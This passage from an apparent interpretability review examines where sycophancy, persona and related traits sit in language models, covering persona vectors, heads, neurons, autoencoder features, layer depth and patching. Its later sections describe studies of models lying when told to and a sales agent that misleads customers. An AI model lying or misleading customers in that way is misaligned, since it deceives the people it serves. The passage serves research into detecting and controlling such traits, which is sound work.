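Persona can be steered from more than one place in a model, so successful steering does not identify a unique location. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and Izawa and colleagues' work on heads is partly an attempt to improve on this kind of steering. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically produces texts with and without it. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations in the residual stream. Researchers can use it to steer the model toward or away from the trait, or to monitor the trait by measuring how far activations point along the vector. Later researchers extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and combined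 them.

A persona vector can't tell us which components produced the trait, because the stream is a sum. Averaging preserves sums, so the vector v at a given layer is exactly

v = e + (u₁ + u₂ + …) + (m₁ + m₂ + …)

where e is the difference in the tokens' starting vectors, and the u's and m's are the average differences that all heads and MLPs write up to that layer. Steering with v pushes along all of these at once. But the sum also suggests a useful measurement. The dot product of each term with v, divided by v·v, gives every head and MLP a share of the vector, and the shares add up to one. Unlike the head contribution score, this would compare heads across layers and set them against MLPs. It would still leave out what later components do with the vector.

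MLPs offer other ways to control the same traits. An MLP layer is also a sum. It computes thousands of numbers, called neurons, and each neuron writes its own fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, searched for the neurons behind several behaviours, including sycophancy. For sycophancy, they ran the model on prompts with a correct premise and prompts with a wrong one, and scored each neuron by

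importance = c × Δa

Here Δa is the change in the neuron's activation between the two prompts, and c is how much the neuron's vector raises the score of "No" relative to "Yes". A neuron with c = 0.5 whose activation rises by 4 gets a score of 0.5 × 4 = 2. The sign matters because neurons that push in opposite directions partly cancel. When Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of Δa alone, removing 50 neurons worked less well than removing 10.

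Researchers zeroed 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, a small Alibaba model, and tested whether it gave in to a user over several turns. The model gave in on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%) before the change and on none afterwards. The difference is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0003 if we treat the two runs as separate samples), although with only 30 questions, the true rate after zeroing could still be nearly 10%. Because the test removed the neurons' activity, it is better evidence about where the trait is computed than steering would be.

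Besides producing sycophancy, those neurons help the model correct errors. Without them, it became worse at doing so in single-turn questions, and doubling the activations of ten of them raised its rate of factual correction from 52% to 88% on 200 TruthfulQA prompts. Liu and colleagues describe a "second-guessing circuit", which accounts for both results. A tendency to say that something is wrong helps the model correct a mistaken user, but it also leads the model to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Someone who tested only for capitulation would call these sycophancy neurons and might remove a useful ability along with the sycophancy.

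The results also differ between model families. Removing the top neurons for refusing harmful requests cut the score gap between refusing and complying by 61% in a Qwen model but had no effect in Gemma. A location found in one family may therefore not exist in another.

The neuron result is compatible with the evidence for heads. Heads have to carry information about the user's objection to the last token, where MLPs may then turn it into a retraction. Removing either the heads or the MLPs would stop the behaviour. In the invented model above, removing the MLPs in layers 14 and 18 works as well as removing the heads in layer 10. A trait that needs several steps can depend on several locations, each with only a few components.

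### Three per cent of neurons

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, seem to offer a similar result for Gemma-2. They trained a probe to detect sycophancy from sparse autoencoder features, translated its weights back into the model's own coordinates, and kept the largest. This selected 3.2% of what they call neurons in Gemma-2-2B and 2.8% in Gemma-2-9B. They then fine-tuned only the weights attached to those neurons.

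The word "neuron" is misleading here because the selected positions are entries in the vector that the MLP reads from and writes to, not the hidden units that Liu and colleagues removed. Every hidden unit reads from all of those entries. So although the method trains a small share of the weights, changing the weights attached to even one entry affects every hidden unit in the layer.

The main test gives the model a user's stated view and measures the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the sycophantic answer to the neutral one. The table shows this percentage for questions about language technology, politics and philosophy.

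| Model and training | Language technology | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, untrained | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 |
| 48 attention heads | 89.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 |
| Neurons chosen with autoencoder | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 |
| Neurons chosen without autoencoder | 50.3 | 86.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
| 48 attention heads | 98.7 | 74.0 | 99.3 |
| Neurons chosen with autoencoder | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 |
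| Neurons chosen without autoencoder | 79.9 | 92.2 | 69.6 |

Sycophancy fell a great deal on two of the three sets but rose on politics in both models, although the paper's text reports a fall on all three. The scores near 50% are also ambiguous, because a model choosing at random between two answers would score the same. Gemma-2-2B may no longer favour the user's view, or its answers may no longer depend on the question.

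O'Brien and colleagues trained 48 heads on material generated from exam, mathematics and trivia questions, and trained neurons on replies to users with false beliefs. Training the heads did almost nothing. The neurons may have done better because their training data were closer to the test, so we can't conclude from this comparison that heads are the wrong place to intervene.

The study has no control with randomly chosen neurons, but the last row for each model is a partial substitute. For that row, O'Brien and colleagues chose neurons with a probe on the raw activations, and its largest weights differed strongly from those of the autoencoder probe. Training these other neurons gave much the same results, including the rise on politics. This suggests the training data mattered more than which neurons they trained. If 3% of neurons chosen at random did as well, the study would be evidence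 that sycophancy can be removed by training neurons almost anywhere in the model.

*Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024) selects hidden units, or neurons, with a simpler rule. It prompts a model to answer questions from opposite ends of a trait, such as extroversion and introversion, and counts how often each neuron is active as the model writes. A neuron belongs to the trait if the two frequencies differ by more than 10 percentage points, so the number of trait neurons depends on the cutoff. The rule also tests only whether the trait can be read from a neuron's activity. A neuron that responds to cheerful vocabulary could pass without influencing the personality of the reply.

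### How many heads a push needs

Even if we consider only heads, steering doesn't give a fixed number of heads for a trait, because stronger pushes achieve the same effect with fewer heads. Suppose three heads write trait differences of 3, 2 and 1 along a direction that later layers read. Pushing all three at strength 2 adds 12, and so does pushing only the first at strength 4. Removal can't be strengthened in this way, because it can't take away more than the heads write.

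Two studies show how much the answer can vary, though both concern reasoning rather than a social trait. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They labelled a step "non-linear" if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often marks a check or a change of approach. They then ranked heads by how well a probe on each head's output identified these steps.

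In their first experiment, they subtracted a multiple of each chosen head's average activation during non-linear steps. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, doing this to the top 7% of heads changed the number of reasoning steps, which averaged about 23 without steering. Doing it to the bottom 7% changed little. This comparison, which Genadi and colleagues lack for sycophancy, shows that a probe ranking can pick out heads that are better for steering than others.

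For their final method, Zhang and colleagues removed the part of each head's output that lies along its steering vector, then rescaled the output to its original length. This worked best on the top 38% of heads in both the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. In the smaller model, that is about 128 of 336 heads, which is more than a few. The change from pushing to removing may explain part of the increase from 7%. If many heads write the same signal, a strong push on some of them can outweigh the rest, but removing the signal requires changing most of the heads that write it. The two experiments also measured different outcomes, so we can't compare the percentages directly.

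The 38% figure is not precise either. Zhang and colleagues chose it on 90 competition problems, where steering raised the smaller model's accuracy from 17.8% to 20.0%, a difference of two problems, and left the larger model's accuracy unchanged. The reduction in text length was clearer, at 21% and 31%. They also describe the method as keeping the top 10% of heads.

In the second study, steering did not work with any number of heads. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, October 2026) asks whether a model can be steered towards correct reasoning. The group, which includes Genadi, used the same kind of probes as the work on sycophancy. They trained a model of 3 million parameters from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search and can go back to an earlier state. Because the rules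 are exact, the researchers could label every intermediate state by whether the target was still reachable.

Probes on the model's activations could predict whether its final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of a solution. The directions were also more consistent over a solution in attention heads than in the MLPs or the residual stream. By the standards of the sycophancy research, heads were the obvious place to steer.

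The model has 22 heads, few enough for Nwadike and colleagues to try many settings. They varied how many heads they steered and compared chosen heads with random ones. They took directions from probes, from differences in averages, and from a search for the vector that most raises the likelihood of a correct answer. None of these gave a consistent gain. On 256 test problems, steering with the difference in averages corrected five answers and spoiled four. That is a net gain of 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +3 (a calculation not in the paper), so the test would probably have detected a substantial improvement. Steering all 22 heads along the probe directions corrected three answers and spoiled seven. Steering the MLPs or the residual stream worked no better. Steering did change the length of the model's solutions and how often it backtracked.

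Steering probably failed to improve correctness because the model has to find out which two numbers to combine in each puzzle, and a fixed vector can't contain that information for every puzzle. A model under pressure from a user has a simpler choice between keeping its answer and giving it up. The failure to steer correctness is therefore weak evidence about whether sycophancy can be steered. It does show that steering can fail even when a trait is easy to read from heads and has stable directions.

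### Units that cut across heads

Attention heads are units of the architecture, and they need not correspond one to one with the jobs a model performs. The count of components involved in a trait could be large simply because heads are the wrong unit to count.

Sparse autoencoder features are one alternative. A feature of the residual stream describes the sum of what many heads and MLPs have written, so it can cut across all of them. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) looks for a sycophancy feature by removing the most promising one in each layer and measuring how much less often the model agrees. The tests are exam questions turned into yes-or-no form and posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The method then picks the layer that maximises

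min(fall in the base model, fall in the instruction-tuned model)

so that the feature matters in both. Selecting by removal avoids the main weakness of steering. The depth of the chosen layer means less, because the search covers only layers after the one that contains another feature under study. And as with the compact directions in the section on distribution, finding that one feature is enough to lower sycophancy doesn't tell us how many heads write it.

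The number of features a trait occupies also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. A larger dictionary may split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the same trait could occupy one feature in a small dictionary and ten in a large one.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights instead of the activations. They divide each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent computes one number from its input and multiplies a fixed vector by it. Training favours subcomponents that are rarely needed, and requires the model to still work when any combination of the unneeded ones is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. This method seems to prevent splitting. When they made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500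 and 7,000. With transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

In an attention layer, a single subcomponent can affect where many heads look, because it can change all their queries. If x is the stream vector, the query of head h is

qₕ = (v₁·x) u₁ₕ + (v₂·x) u₂ₕ + …

Each subcomponent c computes the number v_c·x once, multiplies it by a different vector u_cₕ for each head h, and adds the result to that head's query. If the number is 2 and the vectors for two heads are (1, 0) and (0, 3), the subcomponent adds (2, 0) to the first head's query and (0, 6) to the second's. Removing the subcomponent removes both additions.

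Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In the layer they studied most closely, no query or key subcomponent was confined to a single head. They call this weak evidence by itself, since the method lets every subcomponent span all heads by default. A removal experiment gives stronger support. Several heads in this layer attend to recent tokens, and one of them puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Removing a single query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

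Someone who ranked heads by how much they attend to recent tokens would find several and call the behaviour distributed, while someone who ranked query subcomponents would find one. Both descriptions of the layer would be correct. The heads share the query subcomponent that determines where they attend, but they are not duplicates, because they mostly read different information from the tokens they attend to.

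Sycophancy might work the same way. A single query subcomponent might make a dozen heads attend to the user's objection, and each head might copy a different part of it. The trait would then look distributed in a ranking of heads, and removing the heads one at a time would do little, even though one subcomponent controlled them all. The three persona heads that Izawa and colleagues found in one layer could also share a subcomponent. This is speculation, since Bushnaq and colleagues studied grammar and punctuation in a very small model, and no one has yet decomposed a chat model this way to look for a social trait. Each subcomponent also belongs to a single matrix, so a trait that involves several layers would need several subcomponents.

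A trait can also look more distributed when researchers choose larger units. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model into groups of units called parcels, by analogy with maps of the brain. In Gemma-2-2B, it describes sycophancy as a broad weakening of independent evaluation across many parcels, and uses the parcels to detect and reduce the trait. In the same model, Pandey found 13 heads shared between sycophancy and false statements. The two descriptions may be compatible, since silencing a few influential heads could weaken activity in many other places. A method that compares whole patterns of activity will detect those effects as well as their cause.

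### A comparison on equal terms

These studies don't show which site or unit is best, because they differ in model, trait, data and strength of intervention. A decisive experiment would hold these fixed. The Gemma-2 models would be a good choice, since researchers have already studied their heads, trained autoencoders for them and made conflicting claims about them. The traits should include giving up a correct answer under pressure and a persona such as humour, for which the evidence from heads is strongest. The experiment would rank heads, MLP neurons, residual directions and autoencoder features on one set of conversations, then test them on a second set in which the pressure or the persona prompt is worded differently. It could also include subcomponents of the weights once researchers can compute them for models of this size.

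Researchers would hold every steering method to the same limit on side effects. For instance, they could increase the strength at each site until the model's predictions on unrelated text changed by a fixed amount, or until its score on a general benchmark fell by one percentage point. They would then compare how much the trait had changed. For sycophancy, the limit should also cover changes in the model's willingness to accept valid corrections, because a method that makes the model stubborn would otherwise score best.

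Any steering applied to attention heads can be reproduced exactly in the residual stream. If steering heads works better than steering along an ordinary residual direction, the advantage must therefore come from how the researchers found the directions and spread them over layers.

The same ranked lists would go through removal in sets of increasing size, with the matched controls and the measures proposed earlier for Gemma-2-9B.

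If three heads both steered the trait best and accounted for most of the loss when removed, and other sites needed many more units, the few-heads view would be right for that trait and model. If those heads steered well but removing them did little, they would only be a convenient place to steer. If one feature or subcomponent accounted for most of the trait, but matching it took a hundred heads, the trait would be concentrated in that feature or subcomponent rather than in a few heads. If every site steered equally well within the budget, as Hase and colleagues' results for facts might suggest, only the removal results would help show where the trait is computed.

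## Whether the middle layers are special

Researchers who trace a trait to a few heads usually place those heads in the middle layers. Because models differ in depth, the table converts published layer numbers to relative depth.

| Study | Model | Layers in model | Finding | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 34 | Sycophancy probes peak | 10–15 | 0.29–0.44 |
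| Izawa and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Persona heads | 14 | 0.44 |
| Izawa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Persona heads | 20 | 0.71 |
| Izawa and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 48 | Persona steering works | 18–28 | 0.38–0.58 |
| Izawa and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | Persona steering works | 27–39 | 0.56–0.81 |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Modes of sycophancy separate | 18 | 0.43 |
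| Jain and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Causal effects peak | 22–26 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Output settles | 32–33 | 0.76–0.79 |
| *When Truth Is Overridden* | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Preference shifts to user's answer | 19 | 0.59 |
| *When Truth Is Overridden* | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Preference shifts to user's answer | 22 | 0.79 |

Some studies number layers from 0 and others from 1, which can move a figure by 0.02 to 0.04.

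Even without the rows about the model's output or preferred answer, the figures run from 0.29 to 0.81 of the model's depth. A layer picked at random has about an even chance of falling in that range. The persona heads in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the clearest cases for the few-heads view, are in the last third of the model. In Llama, the same method locates persona earlier, by more than a quarter of the model's depth.

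### Stages of processing

The usual explanation for the pattern is that early layers assemble words from their pieces, middle layers combine information from across the text, and late layers determine the next token. Traits such as humour or deference depend on the whole conversation but aren't themselves words, so one would expect to find them in the middle layers.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for such stages by deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones in models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most changes left 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. They propose four stages: joining word pieces, building features, turning features into predictions, and clearing away features that add noise. Attention contributes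 more, relative to the MLPs, in early layers than in later ones. The model's intermediate predictions begin to approach the final one only after about the middle layer. The paper presents the four stages as a hypothesis and says that their boundaries are fuzzy and that they can overlap.

Later work provides evidence for the early stage. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) finds that twelve models join word pieces mostly in the first 6% to 30% of their layers. In layer 1, a few heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of a word, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece.

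Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied the late stage in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* by tracking how four models answer multiple-choice questions. The valid options (A, B, C and D) reach the top of the model's ranking within the first half of the layers, and the model chooses among them in the second half. To check this, they took the activation at the answer position from a question about sentiment and inserted it into an exam question at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one.

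The middle stage is harder to characterise. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's activations as summaries of texts and tested them on 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The same was true of Mamba, a type of language model that has no attention heads. Being able to read more from a model's middle layers than from its other layers is therefore not evidence that attention heads in particular are responsible.

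Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to training models to predict the next item in a sequence. Four image models trained in other ways kept improving up to the last layer, while one trained to predict the next patch of an image peaked in the middle. If they are right, the last layers are worse for reading general features because training specialises them for predicting the next token.

Researchers disagree about whether the middle layers are where information moves between tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) places most of this movement in the first 20% of the layers. After that, the first token's stream vector grows, often to a thousand times its usual length or more, and many heads attend to it. These heads contribute little, because there is almost nothing to copy from the first token. At about 85% of the depth,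 heads attend to specific tokens again, often nearby ones.

This would be another reason why researchers find a few middle-layer heads for a trait. If most heads in those layers are nearly idle, those still active on a given text will stand out in a ranking for almost any trait. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as attending to the first token if it puts an average of 30% of its attention there, and such a head can still put the other 70% on the conversation. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also notes that models like Llama can mix information heavily in their middle layers. The stage-based explanation therefore fits some models better than others, and its middle stage is the least certain.

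### A late shift towards the user's answer

Keyu Wang, Jin Li and colleagues place the decisive step for sycophancy later. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, they gave seven models questions from the MMLU exam, either alone or with a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, OLMoE-1B-7B, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

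The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. This rate includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, and a model that can't answer a question may copy the letter in the prompt. Models agreed 13.6 percentage points more often, on average, when the prompt used "I believe" than when it used "they believe".

To find where the preference changes, the researchers applied the logit lens to Llama and Qwen at the answer position. After each layer this gives a score l for each of the four letters, which they rescaled:

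decision score of x = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

Decision scores rescale the scores of the answer letters so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. For example, if the letters A to D score 2, 5, 3 and 1, their decision scores are 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0. In layers 1 to 10 of Llama, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer scores clearly above the rest. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer's score rises above the others if the user gives no opinion, but if the user gives one, the score of the user's answer does so instead. The shift happens at about layer 19 in Llama and at layer 22 in Qwen.

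The decision score shows the order of the four letters but not how strong the model's preference is, because the best letter always gets 1 and the worst always gets 0, even if all four are almost equal. The early layers are also hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues replace the plain logit lens with a version that learns a translation for each layer, because early activations may express the same content in different directions from the output. A flat score in layers 1 to 10 may mean that the lens can't detect the preference yet.

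A more basic problem is that the preference for the correct answer also develops around layers 16 to 19 when the user says nothing. These layers are in the half of the network where Gupta and colleagues found that models choose among the options. Layer 19 may therefore be where Llama chooses its answer to any multiple-choice question, with or without pressure from a user.

The second stage in their account is a deeper change in representation. They again used the logit lens to read the model's next-token probabilities at each layer, and measured the KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the opinion. The divergence stays negligible through the early and middle layers and then rises sharply. In Qwen it peaks at layer 27. For Llama, they report the peak at about layer 23 in one place and layer 32 in another.

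They then patched the activation at the peak layer, using layer 32 for Llama. Inserting the activation from the run without an opinion cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. The paper concludes that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

But layer 32 is the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it, so replacing the activation at the answer position replaces the answer. The description of the procedure doesn't specify a token position, but the two prompts differ in length, so the last token is the natural place to patch. The results look much like what swapping the answers would produce. When users gave both an opinion and a level of expertise, Llama agreed with them 46% to 49% of the time, so the patch produced about as much sycophancy as an opinion does. If the 36% is in percentage points and the starting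 rate was also about 47%, the rate fell to 11%. A model that gets two thirds of the questions right and spreads its errors evenly would also choose any given wrong answer 11% of the time. These comparisons are not in the paper.

Such a patch would succeed no matter where the model had computed the preference. Repeating it at layers 10, 14 and 19 would show how early the opinion's effect is present at that position.

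The evidence from clusters of activations is also weaker than it looks. At layer 32, the average activation for opinion-only prompts has a cosine similarity of −0.955 to −0.998 with the averages for the three levels of expertise. The researchers computed these similarities after a principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the overall average. Suppose there are four equally large groups, three at the same point a and the fourth at b. The overall average is then (3a + b)/4. Subtracting it moves the three groups to (a − b)/4 and the fourth to 3(b − a)/4, which point in exactly opposite directions. Values near −1 therefore show only that one group differs from three similar ones. Some difference is unsurprising, because the opinion-only prompts lack the sentence about expertise that the others have.

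### An early signal and a late answer

A signal can appear in the middle layers even if the answer shifts only later. Suppose a 32-layer model is given a question whose correct answer is A, and the user favours B. Heads in layer 14 bring the user's opinion to the answer position, but write it along a direction that doesn't itself affect the scores of A and B. Layers 16 to 19 add 2 points to B's lead if that signal is present, and 2 points to A's lead if it isn't. Later layers triple the resulting lead.

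| After layer | Opinion signal | B's lead without opinion | B's lead with opinion | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 1 | −6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The signal column describes the run with the opinion, and the KL divergence assumes that A and B are the only possible answers. A probe at the answer position can detect the opinion from layer 14, while the logit lens shows nothing until at least layer 16. KL divergence is largest at layer 32, although the leading answer does not change after layer 19. It grows because the model becomes more confident, so a late peak does not necessarily indicate a second stage of sycophancy. Removing the heads in layer 14 or replacing the activation after layer 32 would stop the sycophancy.

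The published locations fit this order. In Llama-3.1-8B, the persona heads are at layer 14 and the shift towards the user's answer is at layer 19. In Qwen2.5-7B, they are at layers 20 and 22. In Gemma-2-9B, separation also comes first, followed by causal effects and then output. But following a persona and accepting a wrong exam answer are different behaviours, so the order of the layers doesn't show that one leads to the other. One could test this by removing the persona heads from Llama and checking whether the shift at layer 19 disappears.

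"Override" may also be the wrong word for what happens in the late layers. In Llama, the correct answer never gains a strong lead when the user has stated an opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* itself says the opinion keeps a preference for the correct answer from emerging. If that is right, the opinion influences the computation before the model settles on an answer, as one would expect if the signal arrives in the middle layers.

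### How a middle peak can mislead

Probes on the residual stream tend to be more accurate at later layers than at the layer where information first appears, because the stream accumulates the outputs of the model's components. Accuracy rises and then levels off, so the peak of the nearly flat curve is little evidence of where the information originated. In Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy probes already do well in the early layers. A head's output doesn't accumulate in this way, but the head reads from the stream, so its output can also carry information computed much earlier.

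A persona can be readable long before the layer where steering works best. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) conveys a persona to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B through a series of statements. The persona is readable from layer 1 in both models, far earlier than the heads in layers 14 and 20. The paper argues that a single attention layer can pool the statements into a summary. At layer 32 in Llama, the activations separate along the direction of the coming answer, according to whether the persona would deny the statement in question. Personas set by a system prompt may work differently.

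The fall in probe accuracy in later layers may have nothing to do with the trait. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear classifiers for ordinary tasks, including science questions and sentence sentiment, do best at 25% to 75% of a model's depth. When the models answered the same science questions through the logit lens, accuracy stayed roughly flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose. The peaks for sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B fall within that 25% to 75% range. Researchers could train a sentiment probe on the same model and check whether it peaks in the same place.

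Some studies leave out the early layers. Jain and colleagues started recording at layer 14 of 42. The modes of sycophancy had already separated by then, so layer 18 in the table doesn't show where the separation begins.

Steering results have a different bias, because researchers usually try several layers and report the best one. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steers Qwen2.5-7B towards altruism at layer 20, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret. The persona heads in the same model are also in layer 20, but the match may only mean that this layer is convenient to steer. Lad and colleagues' deletions also showed that middle layers tolerate disturbance well. Researchers looking for a strong trait and coherent text will therefore tend to choose a middle layer, even if the model computes the trait elsewhere.

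The peak also depends on which token researchers measure. An objection can be read at its own tokens from the earliest layers, but at the answer position only after an attention head has copied it there. The studies in the table measured at different points, from the last token of the prompt to an average over the whole reply. Gupta and colleagues found that when an answer spans several tokens, the first token emerges at a much later layer than the rest. For a trait expressed throughout a reply, measuring only the first token could therefore give a later peak than averaging over all the tokens.

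*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from several models and found that each layer's importance depended on the task, the metric and the model. Shallow layers mattered most for retrieving information and assigning probabilities to ordinary text, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and writing longer answers.

### A sweep over the whole depth

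Patching every layer at several token positions could show where a trait's information moves and where the model uses it. The experiment would use pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user objects or makes a neutral remark of the same length. At each layer, the experimenter would replace the neutral conversation's residual stream with the one from the objection, separately at the tokens of the user's remark, the last token of the prompt, and the first token of the reply. In early layers, patching the remark's tokens should make the model retract its answer, and patching the last prompt token should do nothing. This pattern should reverse once attention heads have copied the objection forward, so the layers where it reverses are where the information moves. If those layers form a narrow band in the middle of the model, that would be much better evidence that the middle layers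 are special than a peak in probe accuracy.

Patching each of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers in both directions at three positions with 150 pairs would take 42 × 3 × 2 × 150 = 37,800 runs, about a quarter of the number Pandey's single-head sweep required for Llama-3.1-8B. A second sweep would patch the attention and MLP outputs separately to find which of them write the signal and which use it.

Running the same sweep on a contrast with no social content, such as positive versus negative film reviews, would show whether the middle layers are specific to sycophancy. If information about both contrasts moves between tokens at the same depth, the middle layers matter for many kinds of information, including sycophancy.

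Comparing models of different depths would test whether relative depth is the right scale. If the information moves at layer 11 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, it should move at about layer 18 in Gemma-2-9B if relative depth is what matters, or at layer 11 again if the number of processing steps is. Stages may not scale in proportion to depth. The change that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use to mark the end of mixing occurs at layer 5 of 24 in Pythia-410M but depends on the first layer in Llama-3-8B. Depth also needs to be separated from size, because the signal Pandey measured peaked before the last layer in small models but not at 70 billion parameters. The Pythia family allows this because its models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers, and those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion both have 32.

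## Whether the finding holds for other social behaviours

Researchers have also looked for attention heads involved in lying, political slant, gender bias and refusal of harmful requests. The number they found ranges from a dozen to several hundred. Some of that variation comes from differences between the behaviours, but much of it comes from how each study counted heads.

### Lying on instruction

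*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023), an early head-level study of lying, used Llama-2-70B-chat, a Meta model with 5,120 heads in 80 layers. The researchers asked it whether simple statements were true, using only statements that a smaller model judged correctly with high confidence. The model got 96.2% of the science statements right with an ordinary prompt, but only 4.4% with a prompt telling it to deceive. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have used the right answers to choose the wrong ones.

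They then inserted attention outputs from honest runs into lying runs, five layers at a time. Inserting layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To find the heads responsible, they repeated the insertion, leaving out one of the 320 heads in those layers at a time. Only 46 of these omissions lowered accuracy on a set of 50 statements. Inserting just those 46 heads, or 0.9% of the model's heads, raised accuracy to 83.0%, compared with 64% for all 320. Some of the other heads apparently make the honest answer less likely.

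Insertion at the same heads partly worked on other topics. Accuracy rose from 3–5% to 64–72% for cities, companies and animals, but reached only 40.2% for inventions and 46.0% for chemical elements. Campbell and colleagues tested only insertion, not removal. Pandey found that insertion can work in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model when removal by averaging does not, so we can't tell whether lying depends on the 46 heads. The heads are in layers 19 to 23 of 80, at relative depths of 0.24 to 0.29, which is before the middle of the model.

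Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, tested the effect of removing attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B. They put an instruction such as "Tell a lie" before a factual question and searched greedily for heads whose removal makes the true answer more likely. With 12 of its 1,024 heads removed, the model gave wrong answers about as rarely as it does without the instruction.

General damage to the model can't explain the improvement. Huan and colleagues count everything except the correct answer as a lie, so a model that produced gibberish would be scored as lying every time.

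The heads may still carry instructions in general and have no special connection to lying. Huan and colleagues traced the instruction's route through the model. In chat models, a few template markers sit between the user's question and the reply. These markers attend to the subject of the question at around layer 10, and to words such as "lie" at layers 11 and 12. The last token then reads from the markers at around layer 13. Blocking these routes made the model worse at lying. The markers mattered much less when the model answered honestly, but a plain question contains no extra instruction for them to carry. A better control would be to ask the model to answer in French and check whether removing the 12 heads stops it from doing so. The same doubt applies to the persona heads in layer 14 of the same model.

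The MLPs are involved as well as attention. Zeroing them at the template markers, in groups of neighbouring layers anywhere from about layer 1 to layer 15, also made the model revert to the truth.

The result covers only lies the model is asked to tell. Huan and colleagues also studied a sales agent that misleads a customer to close a deal, which is closer to what people worry about, but they controlled the agent's dishonesty by steering the residual stream rather than removing heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, they again found that only a few heads in the layers they tested mattered. They place lying at layers 13 to 23 of 28 in Qwen and 10 to 15 of 32 in Llama.

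### Political slant

Political slant looks far less concentrated. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three models with 1,024 heads each to write statements in the name of 552 members of the US Congress and government. They trained a probe on every head to predict the politician's score on a standard liberal-to-conservative scale based on voting records. They measured success by the Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders and equals 1 if they match.

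Layers 10 to 20 contain 352 heads, about a third of the model's total, and many or most of them reached about 0.8. The best single heads scored between 0.846 and 0.861, and averaging the predictions of the best 32 added only about 0.02. Two of the three best heads were in layers 15 and 16 of 32, but the third was in layer 24.

A probe could reach a correlation of about 0.8 by detecting only a politician's party, because the two parties barely overlap on this scale. Suppose each party has half the members, every Republican is to the right of every Democrat, and a probe can detect only the party. Its correlation is 0.75 if it orders the members within each party at random, and 0.87 if it gives all members of a party the same score. (These figures are not in the paper.) Many of the heads may therefore encode little more than the politician's party, which a model can memorise. The probes did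 transfer to news outlets, where the 32 best heads in Llama-2-7B reached 0.80, so the information is not specific to politicians' names.

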